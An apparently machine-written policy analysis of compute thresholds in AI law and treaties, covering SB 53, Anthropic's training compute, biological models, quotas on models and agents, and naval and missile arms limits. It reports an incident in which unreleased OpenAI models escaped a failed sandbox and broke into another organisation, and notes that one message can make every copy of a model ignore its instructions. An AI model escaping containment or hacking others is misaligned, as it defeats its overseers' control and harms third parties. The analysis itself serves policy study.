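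Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4 that the Hugging Face incident fell outside the rules because they relied only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). He also acknowledged that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures.

OpenAI does know its own figures, but it asked for a different kind of rule. On August 21 it became the first major AI company to call for changes to SB 53, a law it had once opposed. According to Constantin, OpenAI wants the law to apply to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and wants developers to monitor them for serious incidents, including conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development,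 so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

OpenAI's amendments would not lower the compute threshold, so they would still not cover the two models if those had used less than 10^26 FLOP. This suggests that the models used more, but only weakly, because OpenAI may have preferred not to raise the subject of a lower threshold, which would put more of its models under the law. Constantin gives no training compute for either model, and leading developers usually keep such figures secret.

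The law's history also suggests that its definition of harm mattered more than its compute threshold in the case of the break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that choosing it over the broader SB 1047 was a mistake. SB 1047, which was vetoed, had the same 10^26 threshold and also set a minimum training cost of $100 million. But it defined a reportable incident much more widely, to include a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. If SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, it would have been because of this wider definition, since its compute test was no easier to meet.

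Legislators narrowed SB 53 through amendments. According to the California State Assembly, these excluded models below the compute threshold and folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, and replaced it with yearly recommendations to the legislature. A 2025 expert report commissioned by the state had also criticised fixed thresholds. *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*, a summary by the law firm FBM, reports that the experts wanted regulators to consider a model's abilities, who has access to it, where people use it and how it behaves in adversarial tests.

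In November 2026 the Governor of California announced recommendations that relate to both possible causes. Wider incident reporting would address the definition of harm, and baseline standards for all AI companies would make the compute threshold less important. The recommendations also include independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The announcement does not attribute the gap in the Hugging Face case to either cause.

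The law's definition of harm therefore clearly failed in this case, and its compute threshold may have failed too. A threshold of 10^25 would probably not have made the break-in reportable unless legislators had also changed the definition. The case is better evidence that a count of operations leaves out when a model does damage and how well it is contained. The models did the damage before OpenAI released them, so duties that begin at release would have come too late. The damage also depended on a sandbox failing, and the same models, with the same training compute, would have caused no incident in a better one.

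The gap also deprived the state of information. California learned what happened because OpenAI chose to publish it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and lists fuller reporting of serious incidents among the improvements California still needs. The state could still act afterwards under other laws. In November its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, arguing that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

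### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

McCandlish's statement is much stronger evidence about compute. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI abilities. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the count includes post-training, so the models don't fall below the threshold merely because Anthropic left out reinforcement learning.

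According to a note that Willison (2025) posted in March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that it expected later models to be much bigger. But more than a year later, most of Anthropic's new models were still below the threshold.

The statement gives no figure for any particular model. "Most" could mean anything from just over half of the models to all but one. "Less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold of 10^25, or 9 × 10^24, which is below it. "Most" also refers to the number of models, not their abilities, so Anthropic's strongest models could all be among the exceptions.

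Vladimir Nesov, who often estimates the size of AI training runs, made this point in reply to backslashN. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26. He guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8, and possibly Opus 5.0, were below the threshold. A commenter under *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier guessed about 10^27 for Mythos. These are outsiders' estimates from hardware and prices, and Anthropic has confirmed none of them.

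If Nesov is right, compute still ranks Anthropic's models roughly in order of capability, with the strongest at the top, but California set its threshold too high to include most of them. Regulators can correct that by lowering the threshold, and SB 53 provides a test for when they should. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the yearly review is meant to ensure that the definition of a frontier model "applies to foundation models at the frontier". By that standard, a threshold that misses models that advanced the frontier no longer works, whether or not those models are dangerous. The department closed its call for public comments on June 1, 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and six months before McCandlish's statement.

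A single model above the threshold brings a company under the law, and a company of Anthropic's size would then have to publish a safety framework. But the framework and the company's incident reports have to cover only its frontier models. If an Opus model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations broke into another company, the incident would not become reportable just because Anthropic had other models above the threshold.

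Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, 凤凰网 reports. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between the two thresholds. Companies seldom ask for rules that would burden them more than their rivals, which makes the proposal more credible. But if efficiency grows between threefold and tenfold a year, it would offset a tenfold reduction in a year or two.

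McCandlish also concluded that much of the recent gain in ability came from better methods rather than more compute, and that as AI systems take over more of the research into methods, progress could speed up even if training runs hardly grow. McCandlish therefore wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of a single run. McCandlish's account of the recent gain agrees with the higher estimates of yearly efficiency gains, but it can't be turned into another estimate without figures for the compute and ability of at least two models.

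Nesov's guesses allow a rough calculation. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods available later in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective, a developer using those methods could train an equally capable model with about 10^26 FLOP. Developers could then match one year's strongest model at the legal threshold the next year, and below it after a little more progress. Nesov used the calculation to make the more reassuring point that matching Fable 5.0 still takes 10^26 FLOP, and matching its successor, Fable 5.2, takes more. How much this matters depends on which model first has an ability that people consider too dangerous.

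### How far off outside estimates can be

Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After McCandlish's statement, he lowered his estimate of the hardware by half and of the operations by about three-quarters. An error of that size is not unusual in an estimate made from public prices, but correcting it moved his estimate from above a 10^26 threshold to below it. Outsiders' lists of models that exceed the threshold, such as the handful known in late 2025, could be wrong in the same way.

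Part of the revision concerns the format of the numbers chips calculate with, which can be 16-bit or the less precise 8-bit. Most older AI chips perform about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit. According to Nesov, Nvidia's newer Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" and makes no adjustment for format.

An H100 chip performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers and half as many with 16-bit numbers. If 25,000 of them run for three months at 40 percent of their rated speed, they perform about 8 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers or 1.6 × 10^26 with 8-bit numbers. Both runs use the same chips, electricity and time, but only the 8-bit run exceeds the threshold. The 8-bit run can train a larger model or use more data, so the difference is not purely a matter of accounting. But inspectors who know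 only how many chips a developer used and for how long could not tell whether the run was legal.

### Biological models

Claude models come close to the American threshold. Regulators have worried about some specialised biological models even though these fall far below it. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as a language model learns from text. Biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design useful proteins, but the concern is that later versions could also help someone make a pathogen more harmful.

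Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California released in February 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, its training took 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's 2024 protein model, has 98 billion parameters, and the company put its training compute at 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The table also includes Epoch AI's estimate for AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes and contributed to the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

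| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the general threshold of 10^26 | Compared with the former biological threshold of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10^21 | 33,000 times lower | 33 times lower |
| ESM3 | 1.07 × 10^24 | 93 times lower | 11 times higher |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 45 times lower | 22 times higher |

The biological threshold in President Biden's revoked order would have covered Evo 2 and ESM3. Neither California nor the EU has an equivalent. Both models also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

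Even a compute limit of 10^23 FLOP would not have covered AlphaFold 2, which solved a problem that biologists had worked on for half a century. Nobody regards it as a weapon, but it shows how little compute a major advance in biology can take. Its developers relied on a design made for the task and on a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades.

Training data can also change a model's risks without changing its compute. Arc left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data, so the model performs poorly on those viruses. If Arc had included them and left out an equal amount of other DNA, Evo 2 would have used the same training compute and been on the same side of every threshold. EvolutionaryScale removed data on viruses and toxins before it trained the small version of ESM3 that anyone can download. Anyone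 who downloads a model can also fine-tune it on the missing data.

Few developers appear to take such precautions. Epoch AI surveyed more than 360 biological models and reported in January 2025 that about 3 percent had safeguards of any kind. It also found that the compute used for the largest biological models had grown quickly until about 2021 and more slowly since. A compute threshold for these models might therefore remain useful for longer than one for language models, provided it was initially set at the right level.

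The *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), from RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 of the most advanced tools by what each could contribute to misuse and how easily people could obtain it. It put 13 in the category of greatest concern, and eight of those were fully open. The ratings are expert judgments about potential misuse, not evidence that any tool has helped someone cause harm. But they show that specialists looking for dangerous biological tools sort them by function and access, which can be judged without knowing a tool's training compute.

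### The case that general models matter more

Specialised tools mostly help people who are already experts. The tools produce a sequence or a structure, and turning that into something physical takes equipment, materials and practical skill. General language models can explain procedures to beginners and help them find their mistakes, so they may give more people the ability to do harm. Much of the concern about biological weapons has therefore shifted to these models.

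The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting and colleagues, gives some support for this. It consists of difficult practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's general model o3 scored 44 percent. Answering questions is easier than doing the work, so the scores don't measure how much a model would help a real attacker. Still, in May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help with biological weapons, and in July OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent.

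A compute threshold looks more useful if general models are the main concern, since they take far more compute than biological models. But a threshold of 10^26 FLOP may still be too high. Anthropic kept the stricter safeguards for later Opus models, and Nesov's guess is that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 used less than 10^26 FLOP. If that is correct, the threshold would miss models that Anthropic itself treated as a possible biological danger. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP might cover them, but it would still miss Evo 2 and ESM3.

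The distinction between general and specialised models is also becoming less clear. A general model that can use software can operate a specialised biological tool for someone who doesn't know how to use it, and no current law adds their training compute together.

### From single cases to a share of the risk

One counterexample is enough to disprove the claim that everything below a threshold is safe, or the claim that every frontier model is above it. McCandlish's statement disproves the second claim for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Even with full compliance, a worldwide ban on training above that threshold would have permitted most of the Claude models released in 2026 and every biological model in the table.

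It is much harder to learn from cases how often a threshold misses something dangerous, because cases come to light unevenly. SB 53 does not require developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold, so the public hears about those that a company chooses to disclose or a victim discovers. That makes danger below the threshold look rarer than it is. But a break-in by an AI model attracts reporters and lawsuits, while the thousands of small models that have done nothing alarming get no coverage, which makes the danger look more common.

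The share of the risk that lies below a threshold depends on how many models are on each side and how dangerous each one is. Suppose 10 models are above the threshold, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a serious incident in a given year, and 1,000 are below it, each with a 0.1 percent chance. The expected number of incidents per year is 0.5 above the threshold and 1 below it, so two-thirds of the expected incidents would involve models below the threshold, even though each model above it is 50 times as dangerous. If each model below the threshold had a 0.01 percent chance instead, that share would fall to one-sixth. An incident below the threshold could easily happen in either case, so a single one isn't enough to tell which case is real.

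## Counts and forecasts of how many models a limit covers

The number of models above a threshold matters to a treaty because inspectors have to examine each one. Negotiators could also limit numbers directly by allowing a fixed number of frontier training runs a year, licensing a fixed number of developers, or restricting how many copies of a model may run at once. These limits are appealing because they are easier to write down than a level of danger and because having fewer models sounds safer.

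### A quota on training runs

If each frontier training run independently has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that causes a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 26 percent for 30 runs and 14 percent for 15. Halving the number of runs therefore nearly halves the risk.

But runs aren't equally dangerous, and developers would choose which ones to give up. A company with five planned runs and one permit will keep the most ambitious, and it can put the compute from the other four into that one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that the largest model released in 2024 used about a tenth of the compute that went into all released models. If a treaty had allowed only one run that year and somebody had pooled all that compute, the run could have used about ten times as much as the largest model did. A quota on runs therefore needs a compute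 cap as well.

What counts as one model is already unclear in Europe, where developers must publish summaries of their training data. OpenAI published one for GPT 5.6 Luna but none for GPT 5.6 Sol, and AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* could not establish why. If OpenAI built Sol from Luna, Sol may not need its own summary unless it differs significantly. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because they share a pretraining run, although they differ greatly in ability and in how often they give unsafe answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to get a frontier model without a frontier training run, including reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller one.

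### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning, who worked on their forecast at the Centre for the Governance of AI, started from Epoch AI's database of notable models. A model qualifies if it is highly cited, widely used, expensive to train, historically significant or was the best at something when it appeared. About 450 entries have compute estimates. They fitted their trends to the 296 from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because models are added to the database with a delay of some months.

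They first forecast how much compute the world will use for AI. Past training runs implied growth of 6.3-fold a year, while an earlier forecast based on chip production and use implied 3.4-fold. They gave the second figure three times as much weight, for a combined estimate of 4.1-fold a year. They then assumed that 40 percent of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028.

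The last step divides this training compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90 percent of the compute, and models ten to a hundred times smaller than the largest used about 9 percent. The program draws models at random from each size class until it has used up that class's share. Kumar and Manning ran it 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90 percent range in brackets.

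| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning checked the method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its range. They call this considerable evidence for the forecast, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years. The check therefore shows that the method can reproduce the past, which is easier than predicting the future. Some of the ranges were also so wide that the actual count was likely to fall within them. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the range was 36 to 128, and the actual count was 54.

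The database also misses models that attracted little attention. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports at least 324 known models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP, only 156 of which qualified as notable. The undercount should be small near the frontier but large among the much smaller models that inspectors would have to watch under a strict treaty.

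Epoch AI used a different method, forecasting from investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models per year, and the number close to the largest. It expected about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 in a slow scenario and 80 in a fast one) and more than 200 by 2030. The estimate of 30 is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so they could share errors.

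### What has happened since

The forecast for 10^25 FLOP did well at first. Epoch AI's list, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models above that level and another 22 that might be, so the true number then was probably between 33 and 55. The forecast for the end of 2025 was 32 to 64. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens more would probably pass 10^25 within months. The forecast implies about 32 new models in 2026.

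The count above 10^26 FLOP looks lower than the median forecast. Only two models on Epoch AI's list have estimates that high, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch AI labels the second speculative. Analysts knew of a "few" by October 2025, which is near the bottom of the forecast range of 3 to 11. To match the median, developers would have had to release about 17 more in 2026. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models don't count towards that total. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known run. The count is not clearly outside the forecast range, and companies keep too many figures secret for anyone to be sure.

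A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain a low count. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Kumar and Manning assumed 4.1-fold growth, but the 3.4-fold figure that dominates their average combines 2.25-fold growth in chip capacity with 1.5-fold growth in the share of it used for AI. Chip capacity therefore grew faster than the 2.25-fold they assumed, and if the share grew as assumed, compute for AI grew about 3.9-fold. Developers may be using more of it for experiments and for running models, or spreading it over more training runs below 10^26.

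### Fixed and relative thresholds

Kumar and Manning also forecast how many models a relative threshold would cover. This threshold applies to any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. They count these models by year of release, so to make the fixed thresholds comparable, the first two rows below subtract each year's median from the next year's.

| New models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
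|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 22 | 32 | 40 | 48 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 17 | 23 | 34 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows every year, and most of the added models become ordinary. The forecast is for about three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028. A model just above 10^25 would then have a thousandth of their training compute, but inspectors would still have to examine it. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is about one person for each new model in 2026, not counting older models. EU law doesn't cover some of these models, such as those offered only in China, but it may also cover companies that modify a model.

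A relative threshold keeps the workload steady by exempting larger and larger models. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, inspection starts at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^25. After three more years of the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports, it would start at about 6 × 10^27, more than 12 times the largest run today. If methods also improve threefold a year, an exempt model could have over 300 times the effective compute of today's largest.

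Kumar and Manning note that the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends on whether the risk comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. The risk of biological weapons depends mostly on absolute compute, since a model that can guide someone through making a pathogen doesn't become harmless when a better model appears. The risk of hacking depends more on relative position, because defenders can use the better model to find and repair weaknesses first. A relative threshold therefore suits cyberattacks better than pathogens.

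In Europe, the growing number of covered models has led to pressure for a higher threshold. France and Germany wanted to spare local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the European Commission had not committed to a revision. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that the 10^26 standard will also rise so that it affects only a few systems. Anthropic has instead proposed a lower American threshold, which would cover more models.

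A relative threshold hardly works as a cap. If a treaty banned training runs above a tenth of the largest to date and everyone obeyed, the largest run would never change, so the cap would be fixed. If it allowed runs up to twice the largest to date, each run could double the limit, and ten doublings would raise it about a thousandfold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight treaty proposals, and the four that specify a training cap all use a fixed number, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

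### Thousands of agents from one model

A quota on models does not limit how many copies of each one its owner runs. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents, all powered by one internal model, reached the solution in about 88 hours. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion tokens. Their combined running time was about 880,000 hours, roughly as many as 440 people work in a year.

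OpenAI had not released the model or finished training it, and switched the agents to a further-trained version partway through. The two versions would have counted as one under a quota on training runs and not at all under a quota on released models.

The number of agents may not have been decisive. The model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's staff passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours. Without a trial of 100 agents on Navier–Stokes, nobody can tell how much the other 9,900 added. But the case shows that a developer can run one model as thousands of coordinated agents within days.

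It can also do so cheaply. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes OpenAI's cost estimate of "millions of dollars". OpenAI has not published the model's size, but if it used a trillion parameters for each token, writing 130 billion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP. California's threshold is nearly 400 times higher, so adding this to the model's training compute would barely change the total. Reading all those messages took more compute, though probably not enough to matter. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing threshold rule imposes a duty on running a model.

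The capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's November 2026 estimate (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Three more years at those rates would multiply agent capacity by 97 and computing capacity by 18. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the best current models, or about 1.9 billion on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro. These are estimates of what the hardware could support, and demand may be lower.

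A quota on copies would address this directly, but a copy is hard to define. One set of weights can serve many users at once, so inspectors would learn little by counting stored copies. Li and Bye instead count continuously running sessions. If a treaty limited sessions, a developer could stay within the limit by running fewer sessions at higher speed or giving each one longer to reason. The parties would therefore have to limit the total work done per second, which in practice means limiting chips.

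Like a limit on chips, a quota on copies would restrain large-scale attacks but not a danger that needs only one copy. It would also limit the damage from faults that all copies of a model share. If a message makes one copy ignore its instructions, it will probably work on all the others.

### Fewer developers

The best case for a count limit is for limiting the number of developers. If only five companies were licensed, inspectors could work inside each one and learn its methods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that only developers who submit to oversight should be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems, and that access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. But easier inspection mainly improves compliance. If every developer already complied, having fewer of them would reduce risk only if it helped in some other way.

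It might do so by weakening the race between them. A company that spends three extra months testing a model may lose its lead, and the more rivals it has, the more likely it is that at least one won't wait. If each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is 59 percent with five developers and 12 percent with 20. A small group can also negotiate more easily, although competition law may stop it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate on safety, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. However, companies allowed to agree on safety could also agree to keep prices up and newcomers out.

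Two developers can race as hard as 20 if neither trusts the other. Rival states would each insist on licences for their own companies, so a quota would reduce the number of competitors within each country but leave the rivalry between countries, which a treaty most needs to calm.

A quota might also change little, because few companies can afford the largest runs anyway. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is that the largest run will take about 16 percent of each year's training compute, which leaves room for about six developers at that scale, a number they expect to grow. But ownership of the hardware has become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, though they also rent computers to other developers.

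Concentration has its own dangers. If a handful of companies controlled hundreds of millions of agents, their executives, or a government that took them over, could do things that now require the cooperation of many people, some of whom would refuse or tell others. Fewer independent experts would be able to notice a mistake. The licensed companies would also have a strong incentive to influence the regulator that keeps their competitors out.

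With fewer developers, accidents would become rarer but larger. Suppose 100 million agents are divided equally among developers, and each developer has the same small chance of losing control of its model. With 20 developers, one failure affects 5 million agents, and with two it affects 50 million. The expected number of affected agents is the same in both cases. If a single bad model is enough for a catastrophe, as with a pathogen, two developers are safer because there are fewer chances of a failure. If a catastrophe takes tens of millions of agents acting together, 20 developers are safer because no single failure is large enough to cause one.

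## What happened when past arms treaties limited what could be counted

Rival states have had to limit quantities they could count because nobody could count the danger itself directly. In 1922 they limited the tonnage of battleships, in 1972 the number of missile launchers, and in 1974 the power of underground nuclear tests. The parties appear to have kept roughly to these limits for years, so the cases provide some evidence of how well a limit works when states obey it.

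### Battleship tonnage

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building or planning a new generation of battleships. Japan's naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of government spending, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The three countries, with France and Italy, agreed in Washington to stop. The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships and battle cruisers each, and Japan 315,000. Its stated aims were to help preserve peace and reduce the cost of competition.

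*Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) explains that delegates to the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 used tonnage because it was the simplest measure and because a ship's guns, speed, armour and age usually varied with it. They could not agree on limits for smaller ships. France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them. The treaty therefore capped the size of a cruiser at 10,000 tons and its guns at eight inches, but did not limit the number of cruisers.

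Cruisers had normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, but navies now built them up to the treaty's ceiling. By 1927 the British Empire was building 13 of these "treaty cruisers", Japan was building or planning eight, and the United States had started two of the eight that Congress had authorised, according to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*. A conference in Geneva that summer failed because Britain wanted about 600,000 tons of cruisers to patrol its trade routes, twice the highest figure the Americans had proposed. During the talks, Britain also revealed that it had measured its battleships by a different definition of a ton, and that they came to 604,000 tons, about 4 percent more than the treaty listed. Hall (1982) says relations between Britain and the United States reached their lowest point after the talks failed. By early 1929 the Americans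 had 33 cruisers built, under construction or authorised, 23 of them with eight-inch guns.

Some of the shift to cruisers would have happened without the treaty, though competition does appear to have moved to what the treaty left open. Fanning reports that American officers had admired a British cruiser of 9,750 tons during the war, and that an admiral proposed ten ships of 10,000 tons in 1920, before the conference. The shift was also smaller than the cut in battleships. The US Navy's advisory board had wanted a million tons of battleships, 475,000 more than the treaty allowed, while the American cruiser programme of 1929 came to just over 300,000 tons in total. Congress might never have paid for the million tons, so the real saving was probably smaller than these figures imply.

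To end the cruiser dispute, the Americans proposed a "yardstick" that would combine a ship's tonnage, age and guns into one number. Admiral Hilary Jones, the navy's expert on arms limits, valued a six-inch gun at 0.96 of an eight-inch gun and a cruiser at the end of its 20-year life at 60 percent of a new one. The advisory board valued the old cruiser at 50 percent. If the factors are multiplied, an old 7,000-ton cruiser with six-inch guns counts as 4,032 tons by Jones's values and 3,360 with the board's age factor. The board complained that such values were subjective, and the Americans kept their figures secret from the British. The yardstick restarted talks between the two governments, but the London treaty of 1930 went back to plain tonnage, with separate limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The United States accepted 18 heavy cruisers, five fewer than it had planned.

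The treaties saved money but did not secure lasting peace. A congressional subcommittee cut $100 million from the American naval budget for 1923, partly because it expected savings from scrapped ships, and Japan's prime minister told parliament that the agreement left "a little surplus for the future". Japan walked out of the next round of talks in January 1936, as the U.S. Naval Institute recounts, and then built the largest battleships in the world.

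By then battleship tonnage was also becoming a poorer measure of naval power. The 1922 treaty let each navy convert two battleship hulls into aircraft carriers, and the navies still had most of their carrier allowance to fill, according to the U.S. Navy. In 1941 Japanese carrier aircraft attacked battleships that the treaty had counted. The limit didn't cause the war, which had more to do with who governed Japan. But even perfect compliance with the battleship limits would not have removed the carriers used in that attack.

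### Missile launchers

The first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, SALT I, produced an Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union in May 1972. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, both sides promised not to build new silos for intercontinental missiles and accepted caps on submarine launch tubes. The agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile.

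Launchers were practical to count. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), drawing on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explains that a silo is large, stays in place and looks like little else, so each side could check the other from a distance. Launchers were also what the Soviet Union was adding fastest. *SALT 1*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that Soviet land-based missiles rose from about 1,000 to 1,500 during the talks, by some 200 a year, while the United States had stayed at 1,054 on land and 656 at sea since 1967.

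But the damage a missile force can do depends on warheads, and

warheads = launchers × warheads per launcher

The agreement froze only the first factor. American engineers had already developed the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile send warheads to several targets. American official estimates from the time give roughly these totals, with bomber weapons included:

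| | 1972 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,700 | 9,200 |
| Soviet Union | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Both | 8,200 | 14,200 |

The number of warheads thus rose by about 70 percent in seven years under a freeze on launchers.

MIRVs also made a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires everything can destroy only 500 silos and has no missiles left. If every missile carries four, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 500 missiles and keep 500 in reserve. Both cases have the same number of launchers. Submarines at sea would survive such an attack and could retaliate, which is a large part of why the danger stayed tolerable.

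The United States had begun deploying MIRVs by 1972, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*, so the freeze did not push the superpowers into them. The American government left MIRVs out of the freeze on purpose. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American talking points, presents the deal as favourable because it interrupts Soviet programmes and "does not affect the things we are doing (MIRV)".

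The same notes argue for comparing the agreement with no agreement rather than with an ideal one. That is a fair test, and the freeze does better on it than the warhead totals suggest. If the Soviet Union had kept adding 200 missiles a year for five years, it would have had 1,000 more launchers and, with four warheads on each, 4,000 more warheads. Nobody knows whether it would have kept up that pace. *SALT Treaties* concludes that the Interim Agreement set only modest limits and was not significant as arms control. That seems right about its direct effect, but it was also the first agreement in which the two countries restrained their nuclear weapons systems, as NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) (SALT II)* notes, and later negotiators started from it.

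Negotiators moved the limits closer to the danger in stages, from missiles and bombers to the warheads they carried. In 1974 President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which no more than 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. In 1991 the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) limited the warheads themselves, to 6,000 on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers.

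Because inspectors could not open every missile to count its warheads, START attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile and multiplied it by the number deployed. The Soviet SS-18 counted as ten, so 50 of them used up 500 of the 6,000 warheads allowed. Inspectors could check a sample of missiles to confirm that none carried more than its attributed number. The rule for bombers was much looser. A bomber that wasn't equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as a single warhead, however many bombs it could hold. START therefore still counted a proxy, though a far better one than launchers, and using it required the parties to admit foreign inspectors.

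### The power of test explosions

A new nuclear weapon design usually needs testing, so a ban on tests slows weapons development. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley observes that neither number was based on seismology, and that the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection. Both countries continued testing underground.

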